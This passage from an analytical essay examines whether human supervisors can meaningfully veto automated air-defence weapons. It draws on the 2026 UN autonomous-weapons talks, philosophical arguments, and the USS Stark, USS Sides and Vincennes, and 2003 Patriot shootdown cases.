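Most of these measures would help a supervisor, but the words "and/or" would let a state rely on a self-destruct mechanism without providing a veto. The draft also sets no minimum for "timely", so a crew with 49 seconds and a crew with 7 could both satisfy it.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that the report now defines these weapons by what they are "capable of" doing without intervention by a human operator. A weapon in automatic mode appears to meet that definition even with a supervisor present, because it can select and engage a target while the supervisor does nothing. The article adds that in a network of sensors and weapons, the parts that make up the autonomous system may change with the circumstances. That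 would make it harder for a supervisor to learn how the system fails.

The report says that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) notes that negotiators removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. A month earlier, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called the requirements for testing, predictability and reliability essential to making human control meaningful. (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross.)

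The negotiators also weakened the requirement for understanding. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that he had reworded one paragraph because understanding is difficult to ensure. According to the transcript of the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the new wording would ensure only that understanding is possible. A weapon could meet that requirement even if the crew on duty did not understand how it classifies a track.

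Governments are already interpreting the result to suit themselves. In another UN transcript, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting for the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that states should decide their own forms and methods of control.

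That conference met in Geneva for five days in November 2026. By the time of the September report, 70 of the convention's parties, a majority, supported negotiating a binding treaty, but the convention works by consensus. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the parties instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty remained open. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

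Even the ICRC's preferred rules would leave much automatic air defense in place. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and warships. A close-in gun that fires at incoming missiles would satisfy both rules, even if its supervisor had almost no time to intervene.

Skeptics can fairly reply that none of these texts specifies how much time or understanding is enough. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair had earlier asked delegates which factors should determine the "amount and timing" of human control, and whether people could exercise it before the weapon selects a target. The published drafts contain no figure for time or understanding. The critics Bode and Watts also require "sufficient" understanding of the situation without defining what would suffice.

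A vague standard can still be useful. The laws of war already rely on judgments about proportionality and precaution that nobody has reduced to numbers, and a single minimum time would suit some weapons badly. But a state could at least calculate the veto window for each type of target and test whether its crews can use it. Without a duty to do this, a government that considers its supervisors adequate needs to show little evidence that they are.

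### The role or the preparation

The critics are right about the veto itself only if supervisors fail because of the role, not because of poor training or displays. If better preparation would solve the problem, the fault lies with particular militaries, and the defenders are right to call for better design and testing.

Hawley's experience doesn't clearly separate these explanations. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army reduced its Patriot crews' experience and training while encouraging them to trust the system, so the crews of 2003 had a difficult role and were poorly prepared for it. Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests after the Army revised its training, particularly when events didn't follow the script. That suggests the role itself was a problem, but he also says that the Army had not made the training substantially longer.

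A fair test would give supervisors good displays, long training on difficult cases and enough time to act, then count the machine's errors they still missed. A comparison group would have to approve each shot. If that group approved the same wrong shots that the supervisors failed to stop, the cause would be the information on the screen or trust in the machine, and requiring consent instead of allowing a veto would not help.

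If the time to veto an engagement is shorter than human reaction time, no experiment is needed to show that a crew cannot use the veto, and training cannot change that. Defenders of automatic fire already rely on settings made in advance for those engagements. The disagreement is over cases where a crew has between about ten seconds and a few minutes, which is long enough to notice an error but perhaps not long enough for someone who has been watching passively to identify it.

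## The view that the human supervisor is the weaker part

A person can accept everything the critics say about supervisors and conclude that the weapon would do better without a supervisor. On this view, people are the part of the system most likely to fail, because they get frightened and tired and tend to see what they expect. The conclusion assumes both that a human veto makes a weapon less accurate and that accuracy is the right standard.

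### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known case for this view. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he predicted that armed robots would eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching figure is a fighter may die if he waits, so he has a reason to shoot first. A robot need not protect itself, so its commander can let it wait and accept the risk of losing it. Designers can also build robots without the fear and anger that impair a soldier's judgment.

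Arkin adds that robots need not be prone to "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to settle on a belief about what is happening, then ignore contrary evidence or bend it to fit. He cites the view that this tendency contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, when the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes fired despite having accurate radar data. He also argues that a computer can combine reports from many sensors much faster than a person can.

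Much of Arkin's evidence concerns how soldiers behave. In a 2006 US Army survey, about 10 percent of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating noncombatants, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so. He concluded in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) that "simply being human is the weakest point in the kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it. He thought there might be a moral duty to use robots if they proved better at sparing civilians.

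He attached strict conditions to this. His laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation, and he listed distinguishing fighters from civilians among the unsolved problems. In a newspaper article, *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin (2020) supported a moratorium until such weapons are shown to be safe and effective, and a ban if they cannot reduce harm to civilians. He wanted robots to work alongside soldiers, not replace them. His own design keeps a veto, which Communications of the ACM describes as a "negative override" that works like a big red "don't shoot" button.

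Some of his argument is weaker for air defense. A Phalanx gun feels no fear, but it protects a ship full of people, so its owners can't set it to wait and accept the loss. The crew's reason to shoot early still applies when the captain decides how readily the gun should fire, although he can decide more calmly before an attack than during one. The Iraq survey provides evidence about angry troops living among civilians, but little about operators at a radar console.

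Scenario fulfillment is more relevant, since computers do not have the human tendency to hold on to a belief under stress. But a computer can apply a faulty description of a target, and it will repeat the error whenever the same conditions recur, on every ship with the same software and settings.

### Wood's case for weapons without a supervisor

Removing the supervisor would be easier to defend if people could control the weapon another way. Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that they can, even when nobody can guide or stop the weapon after deployment. The person who deploys it chooses its equipment, where and for how long it operates, and what its targets must look like. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He holds that control depends on the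 policy loop.

Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that recognizes its targets by radar, engine noise and ground vibration. It can distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. The soldier who deploys it has to know this and keep it away from construction sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be using their machines. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood says the soldier still had control of the weapon, much as someone who throws a grenade controls the grenade but not every fragment.

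Wood is more worried about software that recommends targets for people to approve. He argues that users who simply defer to it have no meaningful control, even if they make every final choice. By that reasoning, a captain who has carefully set a gun's limits may have more control than a Patriot operator in semi-automatic mode who approves every target shown on the screen. This reverses the usual ranking, in which requiring consent always gives people more control than letting the weapon fire by itself.

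The argument assumes competent users who act in good faith, and it excludes weapons that continue to learn in the field. Wood says the argument is not necessarily a case for using unsupervised weapons, and he does not claim that supervisors make weapons less accurate. He answers one objection to doing without a supervisor but gives no reason to remove a stop button that someone has time to use.

His example is also an easier case than most air defense, because an army may be able to choose a night when no farmers are working, while a warship in a busy strait has airliners nearby at all hours. Limiting automatic fire to low, fast objects, as in the earlier example, would protect most airliners only if the system classified them correctly.

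### Whether a veto lowers accuracy

A supervisor who can only veto shots can add just one kind of error to the machine's own, by stopping a correct shot. If he fails to stop a wrong shot, the result is the same as if he had not been there. Unlike the Vincennes crew, who fired by hand, he cannot add a wrong shot of his own.

A veto lowers accuracy only if supervisors stop more correct shots than wrong ones. In the invented example below, a supervisor stops half of the machine's wrong shots and 2 percent of its correct ones.

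| Per 1,000 intended shots | Few harmless aircraft nearby | Many harmless aircraft nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong shots the machine intends | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong shots the supervisor stops | 5 | 50 |
| Correct shots the supervisor stops | 20 | 18 |
| Errors without a supervisor | 10 | 100 |
| Errors with a supervisor | 25 | 68 |

The same supervisor makes the weapon less accurate in the emptier sky and more accurate in the crowded one, so the human is not always the weaker part. The totals also count all errors equally. In the emptier sky, the supervisor saves five aircraft but lets 20 missiles through. A commander might still want a supervisor if another defense would probably stop most of those missiles or if the five aircraft could be airliners.

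How many wrong shots a supervisor can stop depends on what information he has that the machine lacks. A radar can correctly measure an aircraft's height, speed and course without identifying it, because an airliner and a military transport can climb at the same rate along the same route. To tell them apart, the system needs further information, such as an IFF reply or a flight plan, and a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder will not reply. Sharkey, in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), raised a similar problem on land, where programmers have no adequate definition of a civilian to turn into code.

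The supervisor may know that a delayed flight is about to leave a nearby airport, or that a friendly patrol is returning early. A lookout may have the aircraft in sight. Designers could give the computer some of this information, so humans have the greatest advantage with facts that nobody thought to enter.

But information can also mislead supervisors. An officer who has heard a false report that the enemy has stopped firing might veto a shot at a real missile. Giving supervisors more information could therefore lead them to stop more correct shots as well as more wrong ones, and only measurement can show which effect is larger.

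### Whether accuracy is what should be judged

Even if the machine were more accurate, some people would object to letting it fire without human control. Heller (2023), a specialist in international law, challenges objections that treat autonomous weapons as unacceptable because they are not human. Schwarz and Renic criticized his article in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), and he replied in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, thinks the ethical case for autonomous targeting in some restricted domains is stronger than critics usually admit, but that something about such targeting remains troubling.

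In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) grant, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons could follow the laws of war better than people. But they point out that those laws permit soldiers to attack enemy fighters without obliging them to. A soldier can hold his fire out of mercy or on a whim, while a weapon programmed to attack every lawful target would fire. George Orwell, for example, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, did not shoot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench half-dressed and holding up his trousers.

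Shany and Shereshevsky argue that such weapons could use all the force the law allows against every lawful target. Soldiers would lose the freedom to act otherwise, and the people they target would lose the hope of being spared. Shany and Shereshevsky consider both that freedom and that hope part of human dignity. Because they object to the loss of choice, more accurate weapons would not resolve their objection.

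They consider a person on the loop sufficient if he can intervene during the engagement. When they discuss software that recommends targets, they say the formal ability to choose is what matters, even if users are under pressure or tend to defer to the machine. This standard is much easier to meet than Bode and Watts's, because a supervisor who never uses his veto still has a choice. It is harder to apply to the supervisor with 1.4 seconds for each missile, who has a button but may not have time to choose.

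The objection also applies to only some of what air defenses shoot at. A missile has nobody aboard to spare, but an enemy jet has a pilot, and the air defense crew might decide to let the jet escape. An airliner is not a lawful target, so its passengers need somebody to notice the mistake rather than show mercy.

Someone who judges weapons by their outcomes can reply, as Heller does, that anyone who counts the lives compassion saves must also count the civilians whom soldiers without compassion deliberately kill. Shany and Shereshevsky avoid part of this reply because they value the choice itself, whatever the motive. But preserving that choice could mean accepting more civilian deaths, and the civilians who die would have had no say in it.

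A commander could also program restraint, for example by forbidding automatic fire at retreating aircraft. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a machine able to hold back as people do would weaken their argument. They are less sure that such a machine would answer their concern about choice, since somebody would have written the restraint in advance. They also accept that other considerations, such as a dramatic reduction in harm, could override their objection. The remaining disagreement is about how much better the machine must be, and they don't give a figure.

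A more accurate weapon can also lead to a worse outcome if it attacks more often. Suppose that crews firing by hand make 200 attacks and 3 percent are wrong, while an automatic weapon makes 1,000 attacks and 1 percent are wrong. The automatic weapon is more accurate, but it attacks ten wrong targets instead of six and also kills more people lawfully. Anyone judging by outcomes has to count all these deaths, along with any that the extra attacks prevented. This matters less for a ship's last-line defensive gun, which fires only at what comes towards it, than for a weapon that searches for targets.

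### The factual questions that divide the three views

How much a person's choice is worth is a moral question that no accident report can settle. The three views also disagree about facts, and the record can help with those:

- Do people spoil correct machine data? Those who see the supervisor as the weaker part say they often do. Investigators can check this in a particular case by comparing the computer's recordings with what the crew reported and did.
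- Do people catch the machine's errors in time? Defenders of the veto need this to happen reasonably often, and the critics doubt that it does. The best evidence would be engagements in automatic mode in which the machine was wrong and a supervisor could have stopped it. Experiments can add known errors and count how many people catch.
- Do settings made in advance amount to control? Part of this is a dispute about the word "control", but logs and stored rules can show whether the settings fitted what the weapon met, and whether the commander knew their limits.
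- Is manual firing safer? Cases of airliners shot down by crews who fired by hand prove that it can fail. A comparison needs error rates for both modes under similar conditions, including the engagements that went well.
- Can training and design make a veto work? Militaries could compare the same system before and after they change its displays or its training. Trials would need to include unexpected events.

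## USS Stark, 1987, and USS Sides, 1988: two crews that did not fire

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf after its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian fighter. The year before, another American warship in the Gulf had made the opposite mistake. On the evening of May 17, 1987, the crew of the frigate USS Stark tracked an approaching Iraqi Mirage fighter but did not fire on it before it launched two Exocet anti-ship missiles. Both hit the ship, killing 37 people and wounding 21, according to Crane (2019) in *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark*.

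Iran and Iraq were at war, and both were attacking merchant ships in the Gulf. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992) counts 248 attacks on ships between March 1984 and June 1987, 153 of them by Iraq. The United States was on good terms with Iraq, and Iraq's attack on Stark seems to have been an accident. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Declares Stark Was Inside War Zone; Pentagon Denies It*, the Iraqi military said its pilot believed the target was inside a war zone that Iran had declared. US officials placed the ship nearly 20 miles outside it.

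### Six minutes aboard Stark

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp completed the Navy's formal investigation in June 1987. The U.S. Navy (2018) released a copy with the opinions blacked out, but it includes a minute-by-minute chronology. An American radar plane had been reporting the Mirage for about an hour before the attack. At 20:15 the captain, Glenn Brindel, told Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, the tactical action officer on watch in the ship's combat information center, to keep a close eye on the Mirage. Brindel went to his cabin at about 20:57.

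The table adds details from a May 1988 article in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute. Distances are in nautical miles (1.85 km each), and times are approximate.

| Time | Distance to aircraft | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 20:58 | 70 miles | Stark's radar picks up the Mirage |
| 21:02 | | A radar operator tells Moncrief the aircraft will pass within 4 miles; its radar locks on to Stark for several seconds |
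| 21:03 | 43 miles | The operator asks to radio a warning, and Moncrief answers, "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | 32.5 miles | The Mirage turns toward the ship, and nobody in the center notices |
| 21:07 | 22.5 miles | The pilot fires the first missile; a lookout sees a bright light and reports a surface contact; Moncrief notices the turn |
| 21:08 | 12 miles | The pilot fires the second missile; Stark radios two warnings |
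| 21:09 | 10 miles | A fire-control radar locks on to the Mirage; the first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later |

Moncrief had about six minutes between refusing the warning and the first hit. Once the aircraft turned, he had about two minutes to stop it before it fired. That is far more time than a crew gets against a fast missile coming over the horizon, and his crew already had the evidence he needed. One operator was tracking the aircraft continuously on radar, and the ship's electronic sensors had picked up the Mirage's radar.

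The investigation found that Moncrief and others on watch had assumed the jet would fly harmlessly past, no closer than 11 miles. They were preparing to collect data for a report they had to file on the encounter. The ship's automatic radar tracker was out of order. The Phalanx technician had gone to the toilet, and the weapons control officer's console was unoccupied. When an ensign went to take over the console, the ship's second-in-command was sitting in the chair and had to get up. The captain and his watch officers had different beliefs about the ship's state of readiness.

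Some warnings that might have corrected the mistake also failed to reach anyone who could act on them. The main operator of the electronic warning equipment had switched off its audible missile alarm because, he later said, it went off too easily and distracted him. A lookout shouted that a missile was inbound, but the message did not reach Moncrief.

The expectation of a harmless flight had some basis. The *Proceedings* article reports that Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 such missions in nine months, striking 40 ships, and that they flew over American warships every day. None had attacked an American warship. An officer who always assumed that his ship was safe would have been right more than 99 percent of the time, although that figure includes missions that may never have come near an American ship. But the Navy had warned Stark about this danger. Its intelligence messages that week noted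 that Iraqi attack flights were going farther south than usual and that an indiscriminate attack was possible, and Brindel attended a briefing on them the day before.

### Why the missiles and Phalanx did not engage

Nobody gave an order to fire any weapon. The crew could have used Stark's Standard missiles only against the aircraft, and no fire-control radar locked on to it until the minute of the first impact. The crew armed the chaff launchers but did not fire them. Chaff lures radar-guided missiles away from a ship.

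Phalanx was in standby throughout the attack, so a supervisor had no engagement to veto. Those who think people are the weaker part of such systems can reasonably cite this case, because the crew never enabled the weapon to defend the ship. But the case is not evidence of how well a person supervises a weapon already in automatic mode.

Automatic mode might not have saved the ship either. Stark held a course of 300 degrees throughout, and the missiles came from 270, which is 30 degrees to the left of the bow. The *Proceedings* article puts that angle near the limit of the gun's firing arc. The missiles may have approached along the edge of its blind zone. A 60-degree turn to the right would have put them directly off the ship's left side, where the gun had a better chance of engaging them.

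The gun's condition also leaves some doubt. It had intermittently failed one of its operability tests because of a badly connected wire, and the crew had not fired it since March 22, so its monthly calibration firing was overdue. The crew wrongly believed they could do this firing only in an approved gunnery area. The *Proceedings* article nevertheless found no evidence that the gun was inoperable.

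The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reported Sharp's conclusion that the combat system, if used properly, could have prevented the first hit. But three days before the attack, the Navy had tested an Aegis cruiser and a frigate of Stark's class against simulated Exocets off Puerto Rico, and the ships sometimes lost track of the incoming missile. Evaluators reportedly rated the defenses against the latest Exocet only "adequate". So Phalanx could probably have engaged if the crew had selected automatic mode and turned the ship, but it is uncertain whether it would have destroyed both missiles.

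Someone would also have had to make those choices early. The *Proceedings* article argues that Moncrief should have put Phalanx on automatic, locked on with the fire-control radar and altered course when the Mirage turned. He did not notice the turn for about two minutes. Control through settings chosen in advance can therefore also fail if the person responsible doesn't recognize when to choose them.

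The destroyer USS Coontz had handled a similar approach differently three days earlier. When an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles, the crew asked the pilot to identify himself. While they waited for an answer, they turned the ship broadside, put a missile on the launcher rail and armed the chaff launcher. The Mirage never turned toward them, and they did not fire. Stark's crew could have taken all of these steps without deciding that the pilot was hostile.

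### Discipline and the revised rules

The Los Angeles Times' *Stark Skipper May Be Court-Martialed* reported, citing unnamed officials, that Sharp had recommended a court-martial for Brindel. The Navy instead allowed both Brindel and Moncrief to resign. Blaming them seems fair, since they had minutes to act and information that should have alarmed them, but the *Proceedings* article suggested that their superiors shared some responsibility. Commanders in the Gulf worried about mines and embarrassing incidents, and their briefings may have encouraged captains to hold back.

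The rules of engagement already allowed Stark to defend itself. They included a statement that the Navy did not intend "to absorb a first attack", and they gave captains both the right and the responsibility to protect their units. Sharp judged the rules sufficient, but the Navy revised them after the attack.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the revision in his endorsement of the Vincennes inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The new rules clarified commanders' authority to act when an aircraft or ship showed hostile intent, and emphasized that "they do not have to be shot at before responding". In September 1987 the United States also reissued a notice to airmen, warning that aircraft could be at risk if they failed to identify themselves or flew in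 a threatening manner.

The revision probably changed what captains thought their superiors expected of them more than what they were permitted to do. Before Stark, a captain might have worried most about having to explain shooting down an Iraqi jet. Afterwards he also knew that two officers had lost their careers for not defending their ship. A captain who acts before an attack has to infer what the pilot intends, so acting earlier means acting on less evidence.

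### What Carlson saw from Sides

Sides, a frigate of the same class as Stark, was about 18 miles from the cruiser Vincennes on July 3, 1988. It lacked the cruiser's Aegis radar, but a data link let the two ships' computers exchange tracks in real time. Commander David Carlson, the captain of Sides, therefore saw much the same air picture as Captain Will Rogers on Vincennes. He also received Vincennes's mistaken identification of the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter.

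Carlson gave his fullest account in interviews for a later U.S. Naval Institute article. When he first looked at the track, the aircraft was at about 3,000 feet and 350 knots. He asked whether it was emitting any radar signals, and his crew detected none. They were calling it on the military and international distress frequencies but got no answer. He then ordered them to illuminate it with fire-control radar, which usually made Iranian military aircraft turn back, but this one kept coming.

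He looked again, saw that it was still gaining altitude, and told his tactical action officer that it was not a threat. He gave several reasons:

- it was climbing, and slow;
- it was emitting no radar signals;
- it was in the middle of Sides's own missile range;
- no F-14 had ever attacked a surface ship in this way.

Shortly afterwards Carlson heard Rogers announce that he intended to shoot the aircraft down at 20 miles. Rogers did not give the order to fire until it was about 11 miles away, about 90 seconds later at its speed of roughly six miles a minute. Carlson spent that time going over his reasoning again. The aircraft was by then at about 7,000 feet and still climbing, but Vincennes had Aegis and an intelligence team aboard. He decided that Rogers "must know something I don't know" and did not object.

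Elsewhere in the room, Carlson's electronic specialists recognized the aircraft's transponder code as commercial at almost the moment Vincennes fired. Carlson learned of this only after the missiles had hit.

Cox (2018) writes in *The Fog of War* that Carlson had judged the aircraft to be an airliner, but in Carlson's own account he still thought it was an F-14 and called it a "non-threat". Carlson's account makes the case more useful because it shows that a captain could decide to hold his fire based on an aircraft's altitude and behavior, even without identifying it correctly.

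Sides's crew made no error in holding fire, but they failed to pass on what they knew. The operators read the available code too late, and Carlson kept his independent judgment to himself. He later accepted some responsibility for not pressing for a second look. His deference to a ship with better equipment resembles automation bias, except that he deferred to another captain's conclusion rather than to his own display.

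Carlson directed each step himself, and his account mentions no automatic setting on Sides's weapons, so his restraint is not evidence about a veto.

### How far the comparison holds

Carlson had an easier decision than Rogers. Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats and turning sharply at high speed with one of its guns out of action, and the aircraft was on course to pass almost directly over it. Some of Rogers's crew were also telling him, wrongly, that the aircraft was descending. Sides was not in the battle, and Carlson's crew gave him no such reports. If he was wrong about the F-14, Vincennes was the ship most likely to be harmed. His decision therefore does not show what he would have done in Rogers's place.

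He also wrote with hindsight, first publishing his criticism in the September 1989 issue of *Proceedings*, 14 months after the shootdown. Stars and Stripes' *Vincennes probably sought encounter officer contends* (1989) summarized his claim that Sides's radar had shown the aircraft climbing in a non-threatening way within a commercial air corridor. He was arguing against Rogers as well as describing what happened. In the same piece he wrote that Vincennes was nicknamed "Robo Cruiser" and that restraint was "not her long suit", as the Los Angeles Times' *Officer Tells of Vincennes' 'Robo Cruiser' Reputation* (1989) reported.

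The official inquiry found that data from both ships showed the aircraft climbing continuously and transmitting a civilian code, which supports Carlson's account of what could be seen. The records don't show what he concluded from that information before the missiles were launched, and the evidence for that is mainly his own word.

In his endorsement, Crowe also gave reasons to doubt that the information settled the question. An attacker could disguise itself by flying in an air corridor or transmitting a civilian code. An aircraft more than 13,000 feet up and nine miles away, he wrote, could still have descended to attack Vincennes. He thought Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft the same way he treated the supposed F-14. But these arguments show only that an attack remained possible, and a captain who fires whenever an attack is possible will eventually destroy an airliner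 in a busy air corridor.

Carlson's argument from precedent was his weakest. Stark's watch could have made it too, since no Iraqi aircraft had attacked an American warship before the attack on Stark. And by 1988, according to Crowe, the Navy had reports that Iran was trying to fit F-14s with missiles for use against ships. Unlike Moncrief, Carlson checked before deciding. He had his crew call the aircraft and illuminate it, and he looked at its altitude more than once.

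### The pressure to correct the last mistake

With the same sensors and time to decide, a captain who demands less evidence before firing will stop more attackers but also hit more harmless aircraft. After the attack on Stark, the Navy pushed its captains to fire on less evidence. Crowe listed the attack among the events that explained Rogers's decision, and wrote that the duty to defend themselves in good time had been stressed to crews arriving in the Gulf. This is reasonable evidence that the attack made a mistaken shot more likely, though it doesn't show by how much.

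Other conditions had also changed. American and Iranian forces had fought in April 1988, Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, the airfield the airliner took off from, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the July 4 holiday. The revised rules also did not make every captain fire. On July 2, the day before the shootdown, the cruiser USS Halsey warned away a potentially threatening Iranian F-14 without shooting.

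Cases like Halsey's matter for judging how often crews made mistakes. Calculating an error rate would require a count of all the aircraft that American ships challenged and let pass. The 330 Iraqi missions can't substitute for that count because they include flights that nobody challenged. But warnings followed by restraint were familiar in Gulf operations. Coontz, Halsey and Sides all held fire in uncertain encounters.

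To reduce one error without increasing the other, the Navy had to help crews tell attackers from harmless aircraft. Preparing weapons early, as Coontz did, gives a crew more time to look before deciding. Radio challenges can help too, but only if innocent pilots hear and answer them. Cox notes that none of the warnings to the Iranian airliner went out on air traffic control frequencies, which its pilot was using for much of the flight. The crews could infer very little about his intentions from his silence, yet Crowe counted the unanswered warnings among the reasons Rogers had to fear an attack.

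## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: could the crews have stopped them?

Stark's crew left their automatic gun in standby, and nothing suggests that Sides had a weapon set to fire by itself, so neither case tested whether a crew could stop an automatic weapon from firing. Patriot crews in Iraq came closer to such a test. During the invasion of 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, a British Tornado on March 22 and a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, killing three airmen. A person probably authorized the shot at the Tornado, and a safeguard that commanders added after that accident contributed to the loss of the F/A-18, so neither loss seems to be simply a case of supervisors failing to stop an automatic weapon.

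### Patriot's two modes

Two operators run a Patriot battery from a truck-mounted cabin. An officer identifies tracks and decides whether to engage, and an assistant helps with the tracks and fires the missile. The battalion has its own control center, where a tactical director gives orders to several batteries.

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot launches a missile only after the crew consents. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), an MIT course project, divides an engagement into about 20 seconds to detect the target, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify it, and 20 seconds to select a launcher and load data into the missile. Automatic mode saves time by not waiting for the crew.

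Patriot's control logic came from the nuclear-missile defense system Safeguard, in which people gave a single go-ahead and the computer then ran the battle. Patriot's operators could still stop an engagement, but they had few other "decision leverage points", Hawley's term for places where they could influence the computer's choices.

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. Hawley had worked on studies that supported this advice. The studies found the engagement logic too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army kept the mode because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

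The 1991 Gulf War changed that practice. Iraqi Scud missiles left too little time for consent, so crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no Patriot hit one, and the Army trusted automatic mode after the war. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning about the risks of such automation. He says a member of the Army team that investigated the 2003 shootdowns later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

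In 2003, Patriot's mission was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, notes that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, though batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. This restriction protected friendly jets only if the computer classified them as aircraft, and in both shootdowns the crew's screen showed a missile.

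### The Tornado, March 22

At 02:48 Kuwait time on March 23, a Patriot missile hit Tornado ZG710 and killed both men aboard. The aircraft was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF board of inquiry's findings, the battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They queried it by IFF, got no response and launched.

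The mistake began when Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

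An encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the label and the shot. The ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted system, called Mode 4, before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. Yet investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. They thought the most likely cause was a type of power failure that might not trigger the cockpit warning. The crew did not know they needed to follow the procedures for flying without IFF. After the inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after takeoff. Such a check could have exposed the fault hours earlier.

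The battery could send Mode 4 IFF queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted system that all coalition aircraft used. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely. The missing codes may not have been decisive, because a power failure that disabled the whole transponder would also have disabled Mode 1.

The battery was also isolated because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had seen a fuller picture of the airspace. The Tornado had followed the published height and speed for its return, but the people who wrote those procedures had not considered where the Patriot batteries were.

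The crew had about one minute to decide. The board judged that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. That could have reversed their decision, but waiting would have felt dangerous with a missile apparently flying at their radar. The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew had practiced on generic threats instead of learning to spot false alarms. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reported that Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles in the war, but the crew could not have known that in the first days of fighting.

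Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says the crew had less than 10 seconds to decide. He mentions this in passing as an example of how quickly crews must act against ballistic missiles, although the computer had labeled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile. The RAF investigators' one-minute figure deserves more weight because they had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. It is still approximate, since the Times equates the minute with 16 miles of flight, which would require a speed of 960 miles per hour. The two figures might also describe different intervals. The minute could be the whole time the symbol was on the screen, and the 10 seconds the time left once the computer recommended firing. The crew could have called the neighboring battery if they had a minute, but in 10 seconds they could have done little more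 than read the label.

### Whether a person authorized the shot

The RAF board did not name the battery's mode, but its account and two others fit semi-automatic mode. The board wrote that the crew had to decide whether to engage and that they launched the missile. US Central Command, which ran the war, also concluded that the crew fired, in what it called "perceived self-defense", according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes the crew as acting on the computer's recommendation.

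Some evidence suggests that the batteries were in automatic mode. Bertuccelli's slides describe both shootdowns as "believed to be" automatic but offer no proof. The Defense Science Board called Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic". Hawley says that after the Tornado was lost, commanders took a precaution that let batteries remain in automatic mode, which suggests many were already using it.

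These general descriptions don't show what one battery did that night. Hawley says the batteries involved in the later F/A-18 shootdown were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. If crews could set the mode separately for each type of threat, this battery might have been set to fire automatically at ballistic missiles but only with consent at an anti-radiation missile. The RAF board's phrase "autonomous Patriot battery operation" means that the battery was working without direct links to its battalion, not that the computer was firing by itself.

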